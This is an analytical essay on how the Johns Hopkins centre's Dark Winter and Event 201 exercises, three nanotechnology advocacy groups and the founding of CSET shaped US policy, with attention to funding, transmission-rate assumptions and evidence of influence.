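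The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was among the early funders, and the centre later relied heavily on government grants and contracts. In September 2003 its leaders moved the staff of 20 to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a hospital group where they hoped to test plans for treating mass casualties. The group also gave them money they could spend freely. The centre returned to Johns Hopkins around the start of 2017.

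### Two days as the National Security Council

The centre ran Dark Winter on June 22 and 23, 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Its partners were the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank; ANSER, a non-profit research company; and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City. The Memorial Institute and the McCormick Tribune Foundation paid for the exercise. John Hamre, the think tank's president, stressed to Congress that no government agency or contractor had paid (House Committee on Government Reform, *Combating Terrorism*, 2002).

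Twelve current and former senior officials played members of the National Security Council, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. They expected to discuss Iraqi troop movements near Kuwait. Then a mock local television news clip reported a mysterious illness in Oklahoma City.

The illness was smallpox, which has no treatment and kills about 30 per cent of those who catch it. Unknown to the players, attackers had released the virus in three shopping malls and infected 3,000 people. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the players had only 12 million doses. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), offered them three ways to use the vaccine, each with 2.5 million doses held back for the armed forces:

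| Who would get the vaccine | Doses left |
|---|---|
| Patients' contacts and key workers in the affected states | 8.9 million |
| Everyone in the three affected cities, with more for other states as cases appeared | 6.1 million |
| Everyone in the three cities, with a supply for every state at once | 1.4 million |

The players chose to concentrate on contacts and key workers. Six days later in the scenario, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states, and only 1.25 million doses remained. The governor of Texas had used the National Guard to close the border with Oklahoma. Nunn's advisers urged him to take federal control of the Texas Guard, but he feared the troops would not obey, so he sent Keating out of the room to plead with the governor.

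The scenario ended on its thirteenth day with 16,000 cases, 1,000 deaths and no vaccine. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that the health experts in the scenario still expected to contain the epidemic. Their worst-case estimate of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths assumed that no more vaccine arrived and that the authorities could not impose broad containment measures. Later accounts often quoted the million deaths without these conditions.

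### From the exercise to the vaccine order

Nunn, Keating and Hamre described Dark Winter to a House subcommittee on July 23, 2001. The government had already ordered some vaccine. Democracy Now!'s *Bio-Terrorism–a Phantom Menace?* (2000) reported a 20-year, $343 million contract for 40 million doses, signed nine months before the exercise. The first deliveries were due in 2004.

After the attacks of September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched tapes of the Dark Winter exercise and asked for a briefing. Pitt Med reports that O'Toole and others briefed him that month, and that the government ordered new vaccine within the week. The centre's *Our History* calls the exercise "highly influential" in the decision to buy a national stockpile.

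The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 probably did not cause President Bush's decision to buy enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the US. According to The New York Times' *President has already ordered smallpox vaccine for all in U.S.*, he made the decision in late September, before the letters became known. Officials attributed it to September 11 and said there was no new intelligence about smallpox. Usborne (2001), in *America scrambles for antidotes and vaccines*, dates the decision to October 4, the day of the first anthrax diagnosis, when the public was only just learning of the case.

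The anthrax letters had more influence on what followed. A Senate subcommittee opened a hearing on October 25, in the middle of the attacks, with a presentation of Dark Winter. In late November the government signed a contract with the British firm Acambis for new smallpox vaccine. PBS (2001) reported that the government expected to have enough for 286 million people by also diluting its old vaccine. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a study comparing US and South Korean policy, attributes the rise of biological terrorism to the top of the US agenda to September 11 and the letters together.

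Cheney's aide Lewis Libby played down Dark Winter's influence. "It's a dramatic briefing," he told the Washington Post, "but we were well on this road already." Scahill quotes the remark in *Germ Boys and Yes Men* and adds that Libby had published a novel in 1996 about a smallpox epidemic. September 11 made the White House willing to spend the money. Dark Winter probably helped turn a general fear of terrorism into the purchase of a large stockpile, but the government might have bought one anyway, because Cheney and Libby were already worried about biological weapons.

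The centre also had influence through its staff. Henderson was advising the health secretary by October 2001 and ran the federal office for public health emergencies from that November until April 2003. The centre also claims a part in later policy, including the creation of BARDA, a federal agency that funds the development of emergency drugs and vaccines, and a pause in government funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, but these claims are harder to confirm. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), written to explain a large grant to the centre, concludes that the centre strongly influenced policy around 2001 but finds less clear evidence of influence in the years leading up to the grant.

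### How fast does smallpox spread?

The designers of Dark Winter assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, but the players heard in a briefing that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 people.

Several specialists thought ten infections per patient was far too high. J. Michael Lane, who directed the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told *Scientific American* ("Uncertain Threat") that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They become infectious only when symptoms appear, and by then most feel too ill to leave bed. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that hospitals would fail to isolate patients. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, told Fox News (2009) that the exercise had tripled the normal rate and so guaranteed a disaster.

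Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, at a British government laboratory, estimated that each smallpox case in a modern industrialised country would cause four to six new infections, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12 more* (2001). They estimated that the figure would rise briefly to perhaps 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease. Gani and Leach thought that estimates of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks, and that estimates of about two overlooked the immunity many people already had.

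The choice matters because infections multiply with each generation, meaning each round of people who catch the disease from the previous round. The table starts with the scenario's 3,000 infections and assumes that nothing slows the spread:

| New infections per case | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
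| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

At three infections per case, the fourth generation is 37 times smaller than at ten.

The designers defended the transmission rate in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002). They had based it on European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and wrote that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". Some real outbreaks did spread quickly. In 1963 a man who had returned to Poland from India started an outbreak in which 99 other people fell ill before health authorities identified the disease.

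Gani and Leach's estimate makes a transmission rate of ten defensible for patients who fall ill before doctors recognise the disease, but much harder to defend over several generations of infection, when hospitals would know to isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts. The centre chose a far lower rate, of no more than three, for Atlantic Storm, its 2005 smallpox exercise, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*.

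Some of Dark Winter's lessons hold at any plausible rate. The country had too little vaccine for a large attack, and officials did not know who had the power to impose a quarantine. The argument for vaccinating millions in advance depends much more on the rate, because the vaccine occasionally kills people. Scientific American reports that the government's later plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million volunteers relied partly on mock scenarios and models, and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited Dark Winter several times. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance and, after an attack, only people who had been in contact with patients. The number who volunteered was closer to his figure than to 10.5 million.

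### Why an exercise persuades

O'Toole had already described a fictional smallpox attack in a medical journal article, *Smallpox* (1999), to "provoke thought and dialogue". Officials can skim an article or leave it to their staff, but in Dark Winter they had to make the decisions themselves, in front of several dozen colleagues, and they discovered how little they knew. O'Toole recalled that the player acting as deputy defence secretary felt unsure of his decisions for three-quarters of the exercise. Keating said he had learned that something "can cause havoc in my state that I know nothing about".

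The players also testified before Congress. A former senator and a serving governor could describe running out of vaccine during the exercise, and members had more reason to listen to them than to a little-known university centre.

The designers of an exercise choose the disease, its rate of spread and the number of doses, and the players have to accept these as facts. Players who are new to epidemiology are unlikely to challenge a briefing during a simulated epidemic, and they may later repeat its assumptions as things they have learned. Hamre told the House subcommittee that every person who caught smallpox would probably infect ten more, without explaining that this was the designers' estimate.

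The designers' omissions also matter. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett points out that Dark Winter's designers drew on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia but did not reflect that it mainly struck poorly served communities of Kosovan Albanians. The exercise therefore directed attention to managing an emergency and away from the weak public health services that had made the outbreak hard to control. Designers could reduce both problems by running a scenario at several rates of spread and showing officials which of their decisions would change.

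### Event 201 and the conspiracy theory

On October 18, 2019, the centre held an exercise called Event 201 in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Leaders from business, government and public health responded to a fictional coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers streamed the exercise online.

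Within about three months, a real coronavirus was spreading from China. People on social media claimed that the organisers had known about the pandemic in advance or planned it, and they shared clips of the exercise as proof. Gates's involvement gave them a well-known person to blame. On January 24, 2020, the centre said in a statement that Event 201 had not been a prediction and that it did not expect the new virus to kill 65 million people.

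The resemblance is weak evidence of a plot. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, so a coronavirus was an obvious choice for a pandemic exercise. But the organisers' realistic news clips were easy to share without the explanation that they were fictional. Hamre had foreseen a similar problem in 2001, when he stopped twice during his televised testimony to remind viewers that the smallpox attack had not happened.

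### One large donor

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding the centre on a large scale in 2016. Its main grants were:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $2.7 million | Fellowships for people starting careers in biosecurity |
| January 2017 | $16 million | Mostly unrestricted, over three years |
| September 2019 | $20.2 million | Biosecurity and catastrophic risks, over three years |
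| 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity, over three years |

Open Philanthropy also gave $3.9 million for doctoral students. The 2017 grant was about $5.3 million a year, or two-thirds of the centre's expected annual budget of $8 million. Open Philanthropy argued that the grant would make the centre more independent, because government contracts took up its leaders' time and discouraged candid advice. The centre would now depend on one donor instead of government agencies, although the new money came with fewer conditions.

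Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, warned that such a large donor could steer the field towards extreme scenarios. She considers a global biological catastrophe extremely unlikely. She also doubts that terrorists have the ability or the motive to use powerful biological weapons, and fears that talk of such attacks distracts from governments' weapons programmes. Readers debated her article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, under the title *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*

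One reply in the related discussion *What are some reasons people think GCBRs deserve less attention* was that low probability alone is not enough reason to give a risk less attention. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people has the same expected toll as one that is certain to kill a million. Open Philanthropy's more practical answer was that the centre planned to spend only about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophes, and that much of its other work, such as detecting outbreaks early, would help against epidemics of any size.

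Lentzos was right that the money could change the agenda. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that catastrophic risks were a lower priority for the centre than for itself, and planned to help choose the projects. The centre then published a definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" and in 2018 staged Clade X, an exercise about such an event. It credits the definition with "catalyzing a new focus" in the field. Whether this shift was a mistake depends on how likely the extreme events are, which nobody can measure well. The centre's research on them would be more convincing if donors with different priorities also paid for it. The centre's *Who We Are* lists several other foundations and many government agencies among its funders, but does not give their shares of the funding.

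### AI and biology

The centre now applies its experience with dangerous experiments to AI models trained on biological data. In a 2025 article in PLOS Computational Biology, Jassi Pannu, Thomas Inglesby and colleagues argued that developers should test these models before release, looking first for abilities that could help someone cause a pandemic. Concentrating on the worst outcomes would leave most biological research unaffected, but the tests could miss smaller harms.

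In February 2026 Pannu and other researchers proposed in the journal Science that governments control access to a small part of the data used to train such models. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that could teach a model what makes a virus spread more easily or cause more severe disease. The proposal depends on experts agreeing which data are dangerous before anyone has trained a model on them. Controls adopted in one country would also do little if laboratories elsewhere published similar results.

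## Three responses to nanotechnology: the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, ETC Group and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies

In the early 2000s three different organisations warned about nanotechnology. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, run by two people, worried about machines that nobody had yet built. ETC Group, a small campaign group based in Canada, wanted governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research project that received $6 million from the Pew Charitable Trusts, wanted the US government to study the health risks of products already on sale. Officials paid the most attention to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which asked the least of them.

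### One word for two technologies

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made nanotechnology famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined tiny machines, called assemblers, that could join atoms into almost any stable pattern. In later work he described desktop factories in which mechanical devices would hold reactive molecules, bring them together at chosen points and join the results into larger and larger parts. Supporters called this molecular manufacturing.

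If it worked, such a factory could also build copies of itself. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, published in 2015 by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, reports Drexler's estimate that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. At that rate, one factory would become 1,024 in under three hours. A government or a terrorist group could then produce huge numbers of weapons cheaply from common materials. The press focused more on another danger from Drexler's first book, a "grey goo" of self-copying machines that consumed everything around them. Drexler later said that grey goo could not arise by accident and that other risks deserved more attention.

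Most scientists who called their work nanotechnology were instead making very small particles, tubes and films, because materials behave differently at that size. This is partly because so many of their atoms are on the surface. Manufacturers put zinc oxide particles in sunscreen and carbon nanotubes in tennis rackets. The risks were closer to those of any new chemical. Researchers at the University of Rochester found that particles inhaled by rats could reach the liver within four hours, and that some travelled along the nerves of the nose into the brain within a week.

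Governments funded the materials research. President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and proposed raising federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million in one year, according to Lane and Kalil (2005). Congress passed a dedicated law for the programme in 2003. By 2015 the programme had cost about $20.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but it included no focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing.

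### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was Drexler's best-known critic. In 2003 the magazine Chemical & Engineering News published a four-part exchange between them. Smalley had two main objections. The "fingers" that positioned an atom would be too thick for the work, because they would also be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would not reliably come off at the right moment.

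Drexler replied that he had never proposed what Smalley was attacking. His factories would guide reactions between molecules instead of moving single atoms, and they could not make every possible object. Living cells show that molecular machines can build things precisely, though they work in water and with a limited range of materials.

In an official review in 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that fears of uncontrolled self-copying machines "currently belong in the realm of science fiction". The US National Academies, which reviewed the question in 2006 at the request of Congress, were less dismissive. GiveWell notes that they identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. But the Academies did not think the calculations could reliably predict what real machines would do, and they recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental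 demonstrations.

GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible. Most of the five people it interviewed thought some form of it was possible in principle, but the five included Drexler and one of his closest allies. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the survey, disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler.

### Two people and a task force

Drexler helped found the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare society for molecular manufacturing. Its revenue in 2013 was $814,135, though GiveWell could not tell how much of its work still concerned Drexler's version of nanotechnology. It now also gives grants for neurotechnology, space and AI, according to the institute's *Fund the science and technology of the future*.

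Mike Treder, a business manager, and Chris Phoenix, who directed the research, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. In its first press release, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) said it wanted the technology to be widely used, with "effective administration" to limit malicious uses. It was affiliated with World Care, a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors could presumably deduct their gifts without the centre needing its own tax exemption.

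The centre produced a lot for its size. In *CRN Wins Top Honors*, its president, Treder, lists numerous papers, several conference talks and an invited submission to the Royal Society, all in the first year. In December 2003 Phoenix spoke on a panel for the science advisers of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In a six-page review of the exchange between Drexler and Smalley, he concluded that Smalley had failed to show why Drexler's plans could not work. In August 2005 the centre formed an international task force of more than 60 people. In *Blogging responsibly*, Howard (2005) called the founders "two guys" whose impact far exceeded their numbers.

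The centre mostly influenced other people who followed nanotechnology closely. Nanotechnology Now, a website that also carried the centre's press releases, named it "Best Advocate" of 2003. The EPA listened to Phoenix, but it regulates pollution and chemicals and had no decisions to make about factories that did not exist.

In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines. They wanted to move the discussion on to more likely dangers, such as an arms race. Instead, the Royal Society's report cited the paper as evidence that Drexler had retracted his warning about grey goo, and used it to dismiss the subject. This gave the academies a reason to spend only a small part of a long report on molecular manufacturing. The citation is the clearest trace of the centre's work in an official document.

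The centre gradually became less active, without a public crisis. Phoenix and Treder contributed a chapter to a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, and Phoenix still described himself as director of research when GiveWell interviewed him in August 2014. GiveWell could find no figures for the centre's revenue or assets in 2013. The centre had little to sustain it, since it had two founders and no known large donor, and the danger it warned of seemed no closer than in 2002.

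### Did publicity hold the field back?

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons for Open Philanthropy on how donors can build a new field of research. He compared molecular manufacturing with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Both fields attracted a lot of publicity and then grew very slowly. By his count, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s.

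His explanation has three steps:

1. Early supporters wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work. Established scientists resented ideas with little evidence getting more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was also bringing in large sums of money.
2. The supporters disparaged the neighbouring sciences, chemistry in one case and the study of living tissue at low temperatures in the other. These were the fields from which they most needed recruits and grants.
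3. The established scientists then shut them out. In nanotechnology, the federal programme largely excluded Drexler and his ideas. In cryonics, a scientific society changed its rules to keep out people who froze bodies, and scientists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

Muehlhauser repeatedly says he is unsure whether any of this made much difference. He studied both fields quickly, and his main account of the conflict over cryonics comes from a supporter of cryonics. He also dates the federal nanotechnology programme to 2003, three years too late. He acknowledges that the slow growth may be entirely due to doubts about whether frozen people can be revived and whether assemblers can work.

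The difficulty of the science explains nanotechnology's slow progress at least as well as chemists' hostility does. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who took Drexler's ideas seriously, told GiveWell that progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether the technology was possible and how to develop it. If chemists' hostility had been the main obstacle, a donor with no stake in the quarrel could have paid for the missing experiments. Jones thought the field would grow significantly with about $150 million over ten years, which was far more than the Foresight Institute could have spent.

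The two explanations also overlap. Scientists are more likely to forgive a brash outsider who has a working demonstration, and Drexler's supporters had none. Their publicity probably made it harder to get one, but even if they had been more tactful, they would still have been asking chemists to fund something most of them thought impossible.

### ETC Group's victory over sterile seeds

ETC Group took up nanotechnology after years of campaigning on farming. It had worked on who controls seeds since the 1980s, as the Rural Advancement Foundation International, and took its present name, which stands for erosion, technology and concentration, in 2001. Its staff of about ten or fewer worked from Canada, the United States, Mexico and Britain, and its money came mainly from foundations and development agencies as grants. It had no mass membership and relied on long reports, press releases and informal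 lobbying at United Nations meetings.

Its greatest success began in March 1998, when the US Department of Agriculture and the cottonseed company Delta and Pine Land received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers who grew such crops would have to buy new seed each year instead of saving their own. The group called the method "Terminator technology", and newspapers around the world adopted the name. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seeds.

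The group then took the issue to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. In May 2000 the member governments recommended that no country approve field tests of sterile-seed crops until there was enough scientific data to justify them. Though only a recommendation, this worked as a moratorium, and no company has brought the seeds to market. The governments reaffirmed the recommendation in 2006, after campaigners defeated a proposal to allow approvals case by case.

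ETC Group has a strong claim to credit because it found the patent, named the technology and followed the issue through years of treaty meetings. But it had powerful help. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, personally urged Monsanto's board to give up the technology, and many developing countries had their own reasons to protect farmers who saved seed. Monsanto also faced a wider revolt against genetically modified food in Europe, so dropping a product it had not yet developed was a small concession.

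### The call for a nanotechnology moratorium

In 2002 ETC Group began calling for a similar halt to nanotechnology. Its report *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, asked governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials while they set up an international process to assess the technology. The report covered the toxicity of particles, Drexler's self-copying machines and the power the technology might give large companies.

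In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles, who had taken an interest in ETC Group's concerns, was worried about grey goo. In June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. ETC Group probably helped bring the study about, though the prince's involvement made the story newsworthy, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, had appeared only a few months earlier.

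In their July 2004 report, the academies did not recommend a moratorium, but they advised people to avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes into the environment as far as possible, and to treat them as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. They also asked regulators to look for gaps in their rules, as Trust Magazine's *Managing Safely The Gigantic Future of Very Small Things* (2007) recounts. Their advice on loose particles was closer to ETC Group's position than their dismissal of grey goo might suggest.

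No major government adopted the moratorium. ETC Group repeated its call in spring 2006, after nearly 100 people in Germany fell ill from using a spray called Magic Nano to seal tiles. Several went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The group had treated the brand name as evidence that the spray contained nanomaterials, but tests then found none, and a solvent seems to have caused the illness.

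The political scientist Christopher Bosso reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and writes in *Settling into the midstream* (2016) that a strict halt to the technology had little support beyond a comparatively small group of activists. Sterile seeds had been an easier target because they involved a single patented method that offered farmers nothing, no products were on sale, and a treaty body was ready to discuss them. Nanotechnology covered hundreds of products in many industries, governments and companies were already spending more than $8 billion a year on it, and no treaty body had clear responsibility for it.

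### A project designed for Washington

The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, which Congress set up in 1968, launched the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies on April 27, 2005. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2005) announced a budget of $3 million for two years. In March 2007, Pew added another $3 million for two more years, according to the Wilson Center's *The Promise of Nanotechnology*. In 2008, the project also shared a $587,000 European Commission grant with three British and American partners.

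Its staff knew the agencies they wanted to influence. David Rejeski, the director, had worked in the White House science office and represented the EPA at another White House office. Andrew Maynard, the chief science adviser, came from the federal institute for workplace safety, where he had helped run the government's working group on the risks of nanotechnology. Julia Moore, the deputy director, came from the National Science Foundation. The advisory board included executives from DuPont and Hewlett-Packard, two companies with an interest in the technology.

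The project described itself as neither for nor against nanotechnology. Rejeski argued that safety research would help the industry, because an accident could frighten investors and turn the public against every product with "nano" in its name. Companies and officials had watched this happen to genetically modified food in Europe. Bosso found that fear of a similar backlash recurred throughout the early writing on nanotechnology, so the project's audience already partly accepted its argument.

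The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies also surveyed the public, and repeatedly found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In March 2007 it published an experiment in which the Cultural Cognition Project at Yale gave some participants balanced information about risks and benefits. They did not move towards a common view, because people with different cultural values drew different conclusions from the same facts. The result suggested that a public information campaign might not prevent a backlash, and it gave officials another reason to deal with the risks before most people had formed an opinion.

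### Counting the products

Evan Michelson of New York University studied the project and found that its online inventory of consumer products had drawn more attention than anything else it did (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, *New Case Study Explores Influence of PEN Efforts*, 2013). He thought this was because the inventory dealt with products people could already buy. A member of Congress who had no view on molecular machines could understand that shops were selling socks, sunscreen and toothpaste made with nanotechnology.

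The count rose from about 50 products in 2005 to more than 500 in mid-2007 and 1,300 by the end of 2010. Maynard cited it in his testimony to Congress in April 2008, when it was over 600. He argued that, with so many products on sale, nanotechnology would affect society and the question was how much.

The inventory relied on manufacturers' claims about their own products, so it both overcounted and undercounted nanotechnology products. Magic Nano had shown that a company could use the word "nano" purely for marketing, and Maynard once investigated a "nano-kayak" whose name referred only to its small size. Other companies used nanomaterials without mentioning them, so their products never appeared on the list. A rising count could also mean that the word was becoming more fashionable or that the staff were searching harder.

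Marina Vance and colleagues at Virginia Tech later helped rebuild the inventory. In a 2015 paper they reported that 71 per cent of the listed products lacked enough information to confirm that they contained nanomaterials, and that the material was not identified for about half.

The list could show that companies were advertising nanotechnology to ordinary shoppers and that no government agency was keeping track. It did not measure how many people were breathing in or swallowing nanoparticles, or whether this harmed them. It counted a sunscreen that leaves particles on the skin and a tennis racket with nanotubes sealed inside it as one product each.

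### Counting the money for safety research

The project also checked how much the government was actually spending on risk research. Its staff went through the research projects that agencies had listed and rated each one's relevance to possible harm. They included their own $1.5 million a year from Pew in their database and rated its relevance as "marginal".

The results were much lower than the official figures. The National Science Foundation claimed to have spent $24 million on risk-related research in 2005. The project found $19 million with any relevance and only $2.5 million that was highly relevant. For all federal agencies in the 2006 fiscal year, there are four different totals:

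| Who counted | What they counted | Total for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal initiative, 2008 strategy | Risk research, broadly defined | $68 million |
| Federal initiative, annual reporting | Research mainly about risks | $37.7 million |
| GAO | The annual figure, less misclassified projects | About $30 million |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | Highly relevant research only | $13 million |

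GAO, Congress's auditor, agreed with the project that the official figure for risk research was too high, but its correction was much smaller than the project's. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined 119 projects that five agencies had classed as risk research and found that 22 of them, with about 20 per cent of the money, were not mainly about risks. Many of the 22 explored how to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

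Most of the remaining gap comes from different definitions. A study of how particles move through the body might be designed to improve the delivery of a cancer drug, but it could also help toxicologists. The project would rate it as only partly relevant to risk, while federal officials argued that such studies should count. The project's narrow definition was useful for checking whether anyone was answering the urgent safety questions, but critics could fairly say that its $13 million figure excluded a lot of useful research.

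The comparison with Europe was particularly effective, since even members of Congress who cared little about toxicology might dislike the US being outspent. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* put European spending at nearly $24 million in the same year.

### What Congress and the agencies did

The project's staff testified to Congress repeatedly. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, asked for at least 10 per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget to go to research on health, safety and the environment, including at least $50 million a year for specific questions that regulators needed answered. He also wanted one plan for all the agencies and a coordinator with authority over funding. The agencies were choosing their own projects, and nobody was responsible for filling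 the gaps between them.

The House passed the bill by a large majority in June 2008, but the Senate never did. In December of that year a National Academies panel also criticised the government's research plan. The project said in a press release that the panel had echoed its calls for better coordination. The panel did call for this, but it had its own experts and could have reached the same view without the project.

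GAO (2012) reported that official funding for risk research more than doubled, from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. By then it was about 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget, half of what Maynard had asked for. The figures had not become much more accurate, since GAO still found that 18 per cent of the 2010 projects it reviewed were not clearly about risks.

The project probably contributed to this increase. It published a specific figure early and presented it to Congress repeatedly over several years, and auditors confirmed part of its criticism. But DuPont, environmental groups and scientists inside the agencies also wanted more safety research, and spending might have grown anyway as more products reached the market. Nobody has traced a particular budget decision to the project's numbers.

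The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had less effect on regulation. In 2007 Terry Davies, who had helped write the plan that created the EPA, set out for the project more than 25 steps that government and industry could take to improve oversight. In 2009 he proposed replacing several agencies with a single new department, but Congress did not create one. The EPA instead asked companies to volunteer information about their nanomaterials, and critics judged that it learned little. Bosso blames the age of the regulatory system. Congress had written the main environmental laws in the 1970s, industry and environmental groups could not agree on how to change them, and no crisis forced them to. Congress finally revised the main chemicals law in 2016, and the next year the EPA began requiring companies to report on nanoscale materials. By then the project had been largely inactive for years.

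The project also supported a voluntary approach. It helped DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense develop a framework for companies to assess the risks of nanomaterials. ETC Group, several trade unions and other campaigners rejected the framework in 2007 because they feared it would delay binding rules. The project had gained industry's trust partly by supporting measures that ETC Group thought too weak.

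### When Pew stopped paying

Pew's partnership with the project ended in 2010, after five years, and Pew left the field. Maynard moved to the University of Michigan the same year. The Wilson Center kept the project alive through its own science programme, but the project was much less active. The project did not update the inventory from 2010 until October 2013, when Virginia Tech helped relaunch it with 1,628 products.

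A database quickly becomes less useful when nobody maintains it, because products disappear from shops and companies change ingredients. Pew had funded the project for a limited time, but the inventory was needed indefinitely. A government agency could have taken it over, as it could have the count of research spending, but none did. Michelson saw the project as part of a shift in technology assessment from government to private organisations after Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment. He asked how such organisations could be accountable to the public.

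### Why the three cases are hard to compare

These cases may suggest that patient technical work succeeds where publicity and radical demands fail. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had former officials on its staff and figures that an auditor could check, and it asked for a small change to an existing budget. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted governments to prepare for something most chemists thought impossible, and ETC Group wanted governments to stop an industry they were paying to create.

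But these organisations differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had $1.5 million a year and a host that Congress had founded, while the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had two people and no known budget. The project also studied particles that scientists could test in rats. Phoenix and Treder might have achieved little even with Pew's money, and Rejeski's team might have struggled to interest Congress in molecular manufacturing.

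The organisations also influenced one another's chances of success. ETC Group's campaign and the British study came before Pew's first grant, and both made the risks of nanotechnology a respectable subject. A moderate project may have looked more attractive to companies and officials when the alternative was a call for a moratorium. There is no direct evidence that Pew or DuPont reasoned this way, but if they did, ETC Group contributed to the project's success despite opposing its methods.

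Events have not shown who was right about the danger either. No nanomaterial has caused a disaster on the scale of asbestos, but that could be because the warnings made companies more careful or because the risk was always modest. Molecular manufacturing could still prove possible, in which case the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology would look early instead of mistaken.

Two of ETC Group's own campaigns, against sterile seeds and against nanomaterials, make a cleaner comparison because it used much the same methods and a similarly small staff in both. It won a moratorium only on sterile seeds. The reason for the difference must lie largely outside the organisation, in how many companies stood to lose money and whether an international body was ready to act.

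## The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies AI and other technologies important to national security. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, founded it in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. This was about nine times what Pew gave the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. By spring 2021, Matheny and one of the centre's main writers on computer chips had moved to the White House. In October 2022, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Both the centre and its critics attribute part of the government's chip policy to the centre's work.

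### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank

Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier studied why molecular manufacturing and cryonics grew so slowly, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* predicts that people will increasingly ask governments to act as AI improves, and that the benefits and risks could depend on details of funding or regulation that nobody can yet foresee. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advice when that happened, much as Carnegie had paid for nuclear experts years before the Nunn-Lugar Act.

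It also thought that national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority. A country ahead of its rivals can still suffer an accident, and a race to stay ahead could make accidents more likely or tempt one side to strike first.

Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, and defence and intelligence officials vouched for him in private. He had also worked in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included William Hannas, who had been the CIA's main analyst of open sources on Chinese science, and Dewey Murdick, a former chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing.

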